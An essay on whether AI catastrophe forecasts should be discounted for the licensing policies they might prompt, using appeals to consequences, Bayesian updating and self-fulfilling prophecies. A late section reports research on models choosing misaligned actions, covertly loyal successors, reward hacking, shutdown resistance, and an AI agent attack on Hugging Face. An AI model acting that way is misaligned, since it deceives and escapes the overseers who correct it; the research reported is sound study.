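# Whether AI risk claims should be discounted for the policies they would support

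## What is being asked, and five ways to discount a claim

Researchers, company heads and journalists publish estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and campaigners and legislators cite those estimates when they propose new rules for AI companies. Some people who dislike the rules come to doubt the estimates. They may fear what would happen if everyone believed the estimates, or they may distrust the people who give them, since those people often campaign for the rules as well. Such doubt can be sensible or plainly mistaken, depending on whether the doubter calls an estimate wrong, asks for more proof of it, or wishes that nobody had mentioned it.

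Suppose a forecaster says that if companies build advanced AI without new controls, there is a 10% chance it will cause a catastrophe. A listener objects that if people believed this, governments would introduce a licensing regime, requiring companies to get a permit before building or releasing a large AI model, and that the regime would do a great deal of harm.

Both characters have real counterparts. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, is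 on the listener's side. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in The Batch, he warned that a licence requirement for large models would "impede open source development and dramatically slow down innovation".

The listener's objection is one sentence long, and he could mean any of five things by it:

- The forecast is false. The chance is not 10%.
- Whatever the chance is, people should not believe that it is 10%.
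- People should want more evidence before they act on the forecast.
- The forecaster should not say it, or not in public.
- The forecaster wants licensing, so people should trust her less.

Each of these is a discount because the listener wants to lower belief, trust, publicity, or the weight the claim carries in a decision. An argument that supports one discount can be worthless for another, so each needs its own argument.

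### Credence, and two kinds of reason

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a thing will happen and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. On the standard account, a person's credences in a set of possibilities should add up to 1 if exactly one of them must come true. The forecaster therefore has a credence of 0.1 in catastrophe and 0.9 in no catastrophe, assuming nobody adds new controls.

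She does not believe that a catastrophe is coming, since she thinks it nine times as likely that none will. Daniel Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, separates this graded attitude from full belief, which is a commitment to treat the question as settled and rely on the answer in reasoning and action. Much public argument about AI confuses the two, as when an interviewer asks a researcher whether she "believes in" AI doom. When the listener says that people should not believe the forecast, he must mean that their credence in catastrophe should be something other than 0.1, or perhaps that they should form no opinion. A person whose credence falls from 0.1 to 0.01 has changed her view substantially without ever having fully believed that a catastrophe was coming.

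An evidential reason bears on whether a claim is true, while a practical reason bears on whether it would be good to believe, say or do something. Byeong D. Lee (2024) distinguishes reasons that count in favour of a proposition's truth from considerations that count in favour of believing it without bearing on its truth. Andrew Reisner (2009) describes a pragmatic reason for belief as a fact that makes having the belief prudentially or morally good.

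In the example, how AI systems behave in tests is an evidential reason, though people may still disagree about which way it points and how strongly. For example, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face, Ng told an audience in New Delhi that these were "engineering problems to be solved", as NDTV Profit reported, while others took the attack as a sign of worse to come. The damage that licensing might do to open-source developers is a practical reason. It counts against licensing, and possibly against saying things that make licensing more likely, but the damage would be the same whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 40%.

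The same fact can be both a practical and an evidential reason, but whether it is evidential depends on the claim in question. If licensing would slow AI development, that gives anyone who wants the technology soon a practical reason to oppose a licensing law. It is also an evidential reason to think that advanced AI would arrive later under such a law.

### What each discount needs

The listener needs evidential reasons about AI to show that the forecast is false. He might find a gap in the forecaster's argument, or show that developers reliably catch dangerous faults before release. Inferring that the forecast is false from the harm that licensing would do would be an appeal to consequences, which logicians class as a fallacy. In Jessica Taylor's *dialogue on appeals to consequences*, a man reports that a charity which claims to have saved 2,170 puppies from drowning probably saved 138.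 His companion answers that this is a bad thing to say, whether or not it is true. It may be bad to say, but losing donations would not change how many puppies the charity saved last year.

The claim that people should not *believe* the forecast, whether or not it is true, rests on the more contentious premise that the effects of holding a belief can count for or against holding it. Some everyday cases make this premise tempting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), a parent comes home to a suspicious smell, which a teenage son says is incense. The evidence points moderately towards drugs, but the parent knows that seeing the boy as a habitual user would wreck their relationship. It may then be prudent to form no view about the smell. Philosophers disagree about whether such prudence supplies a real reason about what to believe. Selim Berker denies that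 it does in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* (2018), while Reisner wants to leave room for such reasons. Susanna Rinard goes further in *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), holding that evidence is never a reason for belief purely because it is evidence.

A listener who wants more evidence before anyone acts needs neither of those arguments. He needs to compare two mistakes: introducing licensing when the danger is slight, and failing to introduce it when the danger is real. In Fogal's example, a host who is only more confident than not that there is beer in the fridge will check before offering it to a guest, because checking is easy and a mistaken offer would be embarrassing. He is as confident as before and would still bet on the beer. Similarly, the listener can accept the forecaster's 10% and still say that a law with serious drawbacks needs firmer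 support than an offer of beer. Fogal separates this from the parent's case by distinguishing practical considerations that are themselves reasons for or against belief from those that change how much justification a belief requires. The comparison does not automatically favour the listener, because waiting for evidence can also do harm if the forecast is right.

Anyone who asks the forecaster to keep quiet needs to explain what would happen if she spoke, whom she would be telling, and how they would take it. Jeff Kaufman's *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) gives a case where such an explanation is plausible. A researcher runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and sees raised autism rates in the vaccinated group. Many people already hold the false and harmful belief that vaccines cause autism. If the researcher takes the result to the newspapers, parents may refuse unrelated vaccines and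 people may die of measles. If the researcher instead tells the regulator and other researchers and seeks funding for a bigger study, the truth comes out whether or not the new vaccine is dangerous. This advice is about whom to tell, and the researcher can follow it without doubting the data. A forecaster who took the same advice would still hold her credence of 0.1 and tell people who could check it.

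Trusting the forecaster less requires evidence about her, in particular about whether she would have said 10% even if her own evidence had pointed to 1%. If she would have, her saying 10% gives her audience no information. Her support for licensing may bear on this a little or a lot. The same concern applies equally to people who argue against regulation. New Humanist observes that the investor Peter Thiel's warnings about overregulation are easy to dismiss, given his stakes in AI companies, but may deserve a hearing anyway. Companies that warn about their own products face the same suspicion, which has become a public dispute of its own. Even if distrust of the forecaster is fully justified, it only returns the listener to the estimate he had before she spoke, and gives him no reason to think the chance is small.

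People rarely offer these arguments one at a time. Ng's letter in The Batch makes several in a few hundred words. He says he sought out people who worry about extinction and found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific", amounting to the claim that extinction could happen. He says high-school students taking one company's AI courses had become apprehensive about the field and did not want to be part of it. He lists what some people who spread fear stand to gain (speaking fees, donations to nonprofits, campaign contributions), while granting that many who worry are sincere. He also objects to licensing.

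Only the complaint about vagueness bears directly on how likely a catastrophe is. Ng half concedes its limits when he writes that he cannot prove AI won't cause extinction. Vague arguments are a good reason to reject a confident estimate of 10%, but a weaker reason to accept a confident estimate close to zero. The students' worry is a harm from hearing the claim, and Ng doesn't say how many felt it. The complaint about incentives concerns how much to trust some speakers. Ng gives separate grounds for each complaint and does not argue that the claim is false because it is harmful. But someone who reads the whole letter may form a lower estimate of the danger than the paragraph on vagueness can support.

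### Why a risk claim implies no policy

The forecaster has made a risk claim, which is a statement about how likely AI is to cause some harm. Whether such a claim is true doesn't depend on what anyone decides to do about it, unless believing it changes the outcome. Her claim is also conditional on companies building the technology without new controls. If governments read her forecast, impose controls, and no catastrophe comes, that doesn't show she was wrong. "Governments should license large AI models" is a policy claim, a statement about what should be done, and a probability alone can't establish it.

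Yossi Mekelberg argues in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* that a 10% chance of rain is a reason to leave the umbrella at home, but a 10% chance of losing humanity is, at the very least, a reason to stop and take stock. The probability is the same, but a person stands to lose far more in the second case. That is a premise about values, and the case for licensing also needs premises about whether licensing would work and what its downsides would be.

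A rough calculation shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without controls, *r* the fraction of that chance which licensing would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of licensing, with *L* and *C* on the same scale. Licensing does more good than harm, on average, if

*p × r × L > C*

Suppose Anna and Ben both accept *p* = 0.10 and set the loss at 100 units and the cost of licensing at 2. Anna thinks that inspectors would find most serious faults and that licensing would halve the danger. Her expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units, which exceeds the cost, so she supports licensing. Ben thinks that the riskiest developers would move abroad and that licensing would remove only a tenth of the danger. His expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 unit, so he opposes it. They share a forecast and disagree about how well licensing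 would work. Clara puts the chance of catastrophe at only 2%, agrees with Anna that licensing would halve it, and thinks the paperwork would cost only half a unit. Her expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit, so she supports licensing even though she thinks catastrophe is a fifth as likely as Ben does.

The numbers are invented, and the formula depends on value judgements. Putting *L* and *C* on one scale means deciding how many delayed medicines or abandoned software projects are as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the state has no right to forbid publishing a computer program will not accept the calculation, nor will someone who thinks irreversible losses deserve extra weight. A law that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than another law.

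Some real writers hold views like Clara's. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial, plays down forecasts of extinction. Its writers still want the US Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders, and to fund government testing of high-risk models. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the writer calls the catastrophe story a fantasy and thinks spreading it is counterproductive, but wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, which comes close to licensing them. By contrast, Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%, according to New Humanist, and runs a company that builds it. Someone else could give the same estimate and conclude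 that nobody should build it.

Ng himself has kept the two kinds of claim apart. In a 2023 interview (SiliconANGLE, 2023), he described the myth of doom and burdensome licensing as "two bad ideas" that people had put together. A person can reject either idea and keep the other. The listener in the example can therefore say that the 10% may well be right but that licensing is a poor answer to it. He would then be arguing about policy without discounting the risk claim.

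He may reply that in practice a frightened public will get licensing whether or not it follows from the forecast. That could be so, but it is also a forecast, about voters and governments, and he owes evidence for it just as the forecaster owes evidence for hers. The autumn of 2026 offers one small test. After several researchers had publicly warned of extinction, AI executives agreed at the White House, according to the Bloomberg editorial, to a voluntary set of internal controls, outside audits and closer board oversight. One episode does not rule out licences later, but it shows that alarm can lead to other outcomes.

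### The same question in reverse

People also adopt beliefs for the benefits of believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of belief describes a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are much more likely to do so. This gives him a practical reason to expect survival, beyond anything his doctors can tell him. His case is unusual because the belief helps make itself true. Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God is different, since believing does not make God exist.

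People can treat a claim about AI risk the same way. Someone who has wanted for years to curb the power of large technology companies, for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, may welcome the 10% figure because it would help to bring in licences. A manager at an AI company may think that engineers who believe the figure will work more carefully. Both may be right about those effects, but the effects don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The same goes for someone who settles on a tiny probability because optimism brings students into the field.

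Suppose a good economic study convinces the listener that licensing would do little harm and perhaps some good. If he had put the chance of catastrophe below 10% because he expected licensing to be harmful, he would now have to raise his estimate, even though the study contained nothing about what advanced AI systems are likely to do.

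## Why harm from believing a claim does not make it false

The listener who would revise his estimate of catastrophe because of an economic study must be relying on an argument like this:

1. If people believed that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, governments would introduce licensing.
2. Licensing would do a great deal of harm.
3. So the chance of catastrophe is not 10%.

Both premises may be true, but neither is about how AI systems behave. The conclusion follows only if the listener adds a further premise, that a claim must be false if believing it would do great harm. Hardly anyone would accept that premise if they saw it stated explicitly.

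A similar argument rejects a claim because it would be terrible if it were true. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, six men went to prison and later tried to sue the police for beating them. Lord Denning, one of the judges who stopped the case in 1980, reasoned that if the men won, it would mean the police had lied and used violence and the convictions were wrong. He called this an "appalling vista". The convictions were wrong, and the Court of Appeal quashed them in 1991. People reason much as Denning did when they reject a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI as unthinkable because it would mean governments were letting companies risk everybody's lives.

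### Where arguments from consequences belong

Reasoning from consequences is often sensible. Feteris (2001), in *The role of Arguments from Consequences in Practical Argumentation*, complains that logicians have looked only at the fallacious cases. The philosopher Douglas Walton sets out the ordinary form in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*: bringing about A will plausibly have bad consequences, so nobody should bring about A. A doctor argues this way when telling a patient to eat less salt because it raises blood pressure.

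In Walton's form, A is an action. Introducing licensing and publishing a forecast are both actions, so the listener may argue against either by pointing to its effects. He would then have to answer Walton's three questions about such arguments: how likely the bad consequences are, what evidence there is for them, and whether there are also good consequences. Publishing a forecast of 10% might well lead to licensing, but it might also lead companies to test their models more carefully.

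Walton shows how the argument goes wrong with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A speaker claims that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War, and adds that questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. The remark about enemies supports the conclusion that people should not question the war's justice in public, but it is not evidence about which country was in the right. Walton thinks people miss the error because they easily confuse a statement with a recommendation about whether to make it. Similarly, the harm that licensing would do might be a reason for the forecaster to keep her estimate to herself, but the listener has treated it as a reason to think her estimate is wrong.

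Walton also looks at what the people in a discussion are trying to settle. A legislature debating whether to build a dam may stop to ask engineers what the dam would cost and ecologists what it would do to the river, because its members need those facts before they can decide. A parliament debating licences for AI models might likewise stop to ask a witness how dangerous the models are. If she replies that licensing would ruin small companies, she has told the members something they need to know, but she hasn't answered their question. In Walton's example, a jury that convicts a defendant to prevent riots makes the same mistake, because the riots are a real problem for the police but don't make the defendant guilty.

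Accusing a particular person of this fallacy requires care. When the musician Kanye West said that slavery was a choice, Van Lathan replied that West's statements had worldwide consequences. *And then you are left holding the baby* counts this reply as a fallacy because it moves from a premise about what is good or bad to a conclusion about what is true. But Lathan may have meant only that West shouldn't say such things, and consequences can support that conclusion. Critics of AI forecasts deserve the same benefit of the doubt when they complain about harmful policies without saying what they think the harm proves.

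### The same point in probabilities

The listener may reply that he never claimed to have a proof, and that the harm of licensing merely makes the forecast less likely to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in response to evidence, provides a check:

*odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The claim here is that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments adopt new controls. A 10% credence in that claim equals odds of 1 to 9.

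Suppose we start with a 10% credence that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, then learn that the companies' checks are missing dangerous faults. If this finding is 60% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 20% likely in a world that isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the credence rises to 25%. Now suppose economists find that licensing would do serious harm. Small developers would struggle with the paperwork whether or not advanced AI was going to cause a catastrophe, so this finding might be 70% likely in either world. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the credence stays at 10%.

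The ratio doesn't have to be exactly 1. Much of the harm from licensing would come from delay, and delay does more harm if the technology is very powerful. Very powerful technology is probably also more dangerous. A finding that licensing would forgo enormous benefits might then be 60% likely in the dangerous world and 40% likely in the safe one, which would raise the credence from 10% to about 14%. The credence would fall if inspections were very expensive because inspectors had to search thousands of harmless models for a fault that none of them had, since the expense would then be a sign of safety. In both cases, the policy's harm is evidence only because it is connected with some fact about AI.

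Some people who worry about AI make the same mistake in the opposite direction. They say everyone should believe the 10% estimate, because wrongly dismissing it could be fatal while wrongly accepting it would only waste some money. That may be a good reason to take precautions, just as people buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down. But it is no reason to think the risk is 10% rather than 2%, since the size of a loss doesn't make it more likely.

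The mistake also distorts decisions, because it counts the stakes twice. Suppose someone shares Anna's view of licensing (it costs 2 units and halves the danger of a 100-unit loss) but puts the danger at 2%. She expects a benefit of 1 unit, which is less than the cost. If she then raises her estimate to 10% because a catastrophe would be so terrible, the expected benefit becomes 5 units and she supports licensing. But the 100-unit loss already accounted for how terrible it would be. The listener makes the opposite error if he starts at 10%, puts the cost of licensing at 4 units, and then cuts his estimate of the danger to 5% because licensing is so expensive. His expected benefit drops from 5 units to 2.5, which is less than the cost, so he rejects a law that was worth having by his original estimate.

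### Arguments that only look like the fallacy

Some good arguments also reject a claim because it has an unwelcome consequence. In a reductio ad absurdum, someone assumes a claim, derives a consequence, and rejects the claim because the consequence is false. Suppose an activist argues that any technology whose makers don't understand how it works will probably cause a disaster. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and no disaster followed. The activist's principle must be wrong, and anyone who relied on it alone should lower their estimate. The principle fails because it implies something that didn't happen, regardless of whether that consequence was pleasant.

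Being sure that governments should not license AI models is not a good reason to reject the forecaster's 10%, even if that estimate helps imply that they should. A listener might argue that the 10%, together with plausible assumptions about values and about how well licensing works, implies that governments should license AI, so one of those premises is false, and it may as well be the 10%. The logic is valid, and people reason this way in ethics when they doubt a principle because it implies something monstrous. But if the listener is certain because he has weighed the danger against the drawbacks of licensing and judged the danger to be low, he can't use that certainty to support his low estimate. If his certainty depends on something else, such as a conviction that governments have no right to restrict software, it gives him reason to doubt the assumptions about values, not the 10%.

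Harm can also be evidence against a theory that predicted success. Trofim Lysenko, who dominated Soviet agricultural science under Stalin, rejected genetics and promised larger harvests from his own methods. The larger harvests did not come, which counted against his theory because it had predicted them. The same kind of argument can support either more or less concern about AI. If a theory predicts that testing models before release will catch dangerous behaviour, and companies test thoroughly but dangerous behaviour keeps appearing after release, people should lose confidence in the testing. People should also lose confidence in a theory that models above a certain size will try to escape human control if several generations of larger models never try. A finding that licences are costly is not evidence against either theory, because neither predicted that licences would be cheap.

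Of the arguments that resemble rejecting a claim because believing it would do harm, the one that matters most in public debate appeals to past false alarms. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he called for population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Famine on that scale never came. A sceptic can cite such cases to argue that people have often used predictions of disaster to demand sweeping powers, that the predictions usually failed, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe are of the same kind. This is a respectable argument from base rates, meaning how often things of a certain kind happen. It depends on the predictions having been wrong, so Ehrlich's forecast would count even if he had called for no policy at all.

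How much past false alarms should lower our estimate of the danger from AI depends on which warnings we count. Many warnings about industrial chemicals came true, including those about asbestos and leaded petrol. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. They were right, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict the gases. No warning of human extinction has come true, but nobody would be alive to record it if one had. Warnings that led people to avert a disaster also look like false alarms later.

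Suppose, to be generous to the sceptic, that 1 warning in 25 came true. A reasonable starting estimate would then be 4%, before looking at anything specific to AI. If he then learned something about the systems themselves that was four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, his odds would rise from 1 to 24 to 4 to 24, and his credence from 4% to about 14%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a record of false alarms can justify a low starting estimate that evidence about AI can still raise. That record is a strong reply to anyone who is alarmed only because other people are, but much weaker against someone who cites the behaviour of actual systems, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which the sceptic still has to address.

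### Predictions that change their own chances

Believing a forecast sometimes affects whether it comes true, though the argument so far has assumed that it does not. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932 the imaginary Last National Bank is solvent until a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He also names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event never happens.

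Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the test of whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. If the depositors had thought the bank was sound, it would have survived. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think they believed the claim because it was true all along. Such a prophecy sustains what Merton called a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite the collapse as proof that he was right. Biggs points out that this mistake is easy to make because banks also fail when they really are insolvent.

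A warning about AI could help prevent what it predicts or help bring it about. Companies that take it seriously might test their models better, which would make the warning partly self-defeating. Or they might conclude that a rival will soon build something dangerously powerful and hurry to build it first. Merton describes two nations that come to think war is inevitable, arm against each other, and so help to cause it. A forum thread, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, suggests the essay *Situational Awareness* and the race between AI developers as a possible case. By Biggs's test, this example would count only if the race would have been slower without the essay, and companies had commercial reasons to hurry anyway.

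The year 2000 computer problem is a disputed example of a self-defeating warning. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and in the 1990s engineers warned that many computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Many of the engineers credit the repairs. Sceptics answer that countries and small firms that had done very little had about as little trouble. The engineers reply that these countries and firms relied less on old computer systems and often ran software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. Engineers certainly found and fixed real faults, so the warning had some basis, but it is much harder to say how bad things would have been without the repairs.

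Some economists thought effects like these made reliable forecasting impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon that year in his work on election forecasts. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from a public one, which people react to, and asked whether a public prediction could account for the reaction and still come true.

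Suppose that if nobody hears a forecast, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%. If a forecaster announces a risk of *x*, and her audience takes more care the higher *x* is, the true risk becomes

*R(x) = 0.20 − 0.5x*

The formula can only hold for announcements of up to 40%, at which point the risk reaches zero. If she announces 20%, people take precautions and the true risk falls to 10%. Her forecast was right until she published it. If she announces 10% to allow for this, people take less care and the risk is 15%. If she announces 15%, it is 12.5%. To find an announcement that remains true after people have heard it, she needs the value at which *x* and *R(x)* are equal:

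*x = 0.20 − 0.5x*, so *1.5x = 0.20*, and *x ≈ 0.133*

If she announces about 13.3%, the precautions people take in response will bring the risk to about 13.3%. This is the only fixed point in this example.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple way to see why there is often an announcement that matches the risk it produces. In a square with the announced risk along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, the two are equal along one diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal somewhere, and the announcement is correct where it does.

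People sometimes respond abruptly to an announced risk. Imagine a parliament that introduces strict controls if the announced risk is 15% or more and otherwise does nothing. The risk is 20% without the controls and 5% with them. Any announcement below 15% leaves the risk at 20%, and any announcement of 15% or more lowers it to 5%, so no announced figure comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

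Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. She would have to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the audience in the example were only half as responsive, the formula would be 0.20 − 0.25*x* and the self-consistent figure would be 16%. Nobody knows how responsive governments and AI companies are to published probabilities, so a forecaster who tries to correct for her own influence has to guess about politics as well as technology.

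She may also have a reason to avoid the fixed point. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. Lower scores are better. When forecasts don't influence events, a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing what she believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this is generally not true when forecasts do influence events. In the example, the fixed point of 13.3% has an expected score of about 0.116. Announcing 22.5% would lower the true risk to 8.75% and give an expected score of about 0.099. She would do better by exaggerating, because a frightened audience makes catastrophe rarer and therefore easier to predict.

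A self-fulfilling forecast can raise a risk and still overstate it. In a simple model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the true probability moves some fraction of the way towards the announced one. If the risk would otherwise be 10%, and it moves a fifth of the way towards an announcement of 30%, it ends up at 14%. The forecast has added 4 percentage points to the risk but is still 16 points too high. Announcing a figure makes it correct only if the probability moves all the way to that figure, as in Merton's bank run.

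If belief in the forecast would make AI companies more careful, it could lower the chance of catastrophe, but only once people believe it, and only because the companies are more careful. If the forecast turns out false because people acted on it, they still have no reason to stop taking precautions.

### Stating the condition

A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by attaching a condition, as the original 10% forecast did. "The risk is 20% if nobody takes new precautions" remains true however people respond to it. Hinton's estimate is also conditional. If a speaker says only "more than 10% within a decade", the audience has to guess whether he has already allowed for laws that his warning might help to pass.

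Conditional forecasts also separate questions that people tend to disagree about independently. A forecaster might put the risk at 20% without new controls and 5% with them, and the chance that governments will adopt them at 40%. Her overall estimate is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. If her warnings raise the chance of controls to 80%, the overall estimate falls to 8%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. A newspaper that reported only the overall estimates might say she had lost confidence in her warnings.

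"If governments adopt no new controls" could mean the world as it would be if governments held back whatever happened, or only those worlds in which they turn out not to act. Governments are more likely to act after frightening accidents, so the worlds in which they never act will tend to be those in which there was little cause for concern about AI. A risk estimate for those worlds would be lower than an estimate of what would happen if governments held back regardless. People deciding whether to pass a law need the latter. If the forecaster also means to exclude voluntary changes by companies, the condition should say so, because engineers may respond to a warning long before any parliament does.

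Conditional forecasts are harder to check. If governments do adopt controls, nobody will find out whether the 20% forecast was right for a world without them. A forecaster can partly make up for this by also predicting whether earlier events will happen, such as models evading particular tests before any law takes effect.

### Training on stories about bad AI

One kind of self-fulfilling prophecy is specific to AI. Companies build language models by training them to predict enormous quantities of text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers don't want. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout (2025), worried that learning to predict such text may make a model more likely to behave that way. He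 asked for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small comparisons of ways to prevent it, and, if those gave positive results, a large trial at an AI company. But Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled study. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The fictional systems behaved badly in one set of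 documents and well in the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one scenario the model has to design its successor, and it can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to situations that the documents had not covered. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any further training:

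| Text about AI in training | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers added about 2,800 stories of bad AI per question on average, but misaligned choices rose by only six percentage points on those questions and did not rise on the held-back questions. Stories of good AI reduced misaligned choices by far more, including on the held-back questions. Removing discussion of AI also reduced them, which suggests that ordinary web text does make models more misaligned. But the blocklist removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as the alarming kind, so the result can't be attributed to warnings about AI in particular.

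Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it further on examples of helpful and safe conversation. When Tice and colleagues did the same, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. In some of their other experiments, adding the bad stories only late in training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. An earlier post on the work, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reported that harmless further training could weaken the effect of safety training and move models back towards their earlier behaviour.

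The models were small and answered one question at a time by picking one of two options. They couldn't use tools or carry out long tasks, so the scores measure which option a model favours and are weak evidence of what a capable system would do over a week's work. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, which makes a six-point difference hard to interpret, and their safety training was simpler than what large companies use.

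Related work makes the general mechanism more plausible. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models could become broadly misaligned under realistic training conditions after learning to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Ordinary safety training then made the models behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned when carrying out tasks on their own. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers also trained the models on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad. So what a model has read about a behaviour can affect what else it does after learning that behaviour.

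A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* expected critics to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" by telling people who worry about AI that their own speculation is the real problem. This criticism bears on whether worried people should publish less, but it can't support the claim that the danger is small, because speculation can only be the problem if it makes AI systems more dangerous. A critic who accepts that has identified another way a catastrophe could happen, and should raise their estimate of the risk slightly.

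The experiments should make everyone more careful about what bad behaviour in a model proves. Some researchers have argued for years that a capable system will resist being shut down because it can't achieve any goal once it is off. A model's resistance to shutdown in a test is weaker evidence for this argument if the model was trained on thousands of pages in which AI systems resist shutdown, since it might be imitating them. The developers have a model that resists shutdown in either case, but if it is imitating its training data, they may be able to fix it by changing that data.

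## Whether harm can be a reason not to believe

The listener may accept that the harm that licensing would do isn't evidence about how AI systems will behave. He can still say that people ought not to believe the 10% forecast, because the world would go worse if they did. Evidentialists reject this because they think only evidence can be a reason for belief. Pragmatists think the good or harm a belief does can be a reason too.

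### Clifford's ship and James's conditions

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, but he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, trusts in Providence, and watches it leave without worry. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. His confidence was sincere, but Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

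The shipowner stifled his doubts because acting on them would have cost him money, and a listener who dreads licensing may do the same with his doubts about AI. Clifford's second story applies to the other side of the debate. Some agitators on an island accuse the followers of an unpopular religion of stealing children. Like the shipowner, the agitators are sincere, but a commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have learned this if they had looked. A campaigner who, without checking, accused an AI company of hiding a deadly fault would be in the same position.

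Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. But he also says that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, so a government could take precautions against AI without believing that a catastrophe was coming.

He defends the rule largely by pointing to the harm of breaking it. People who believe whatever suits them become credulous, he argues, and a credulous society produces liars. Anyone who can name an unsupported belief that does more good than harm can therefore challenge his argument.

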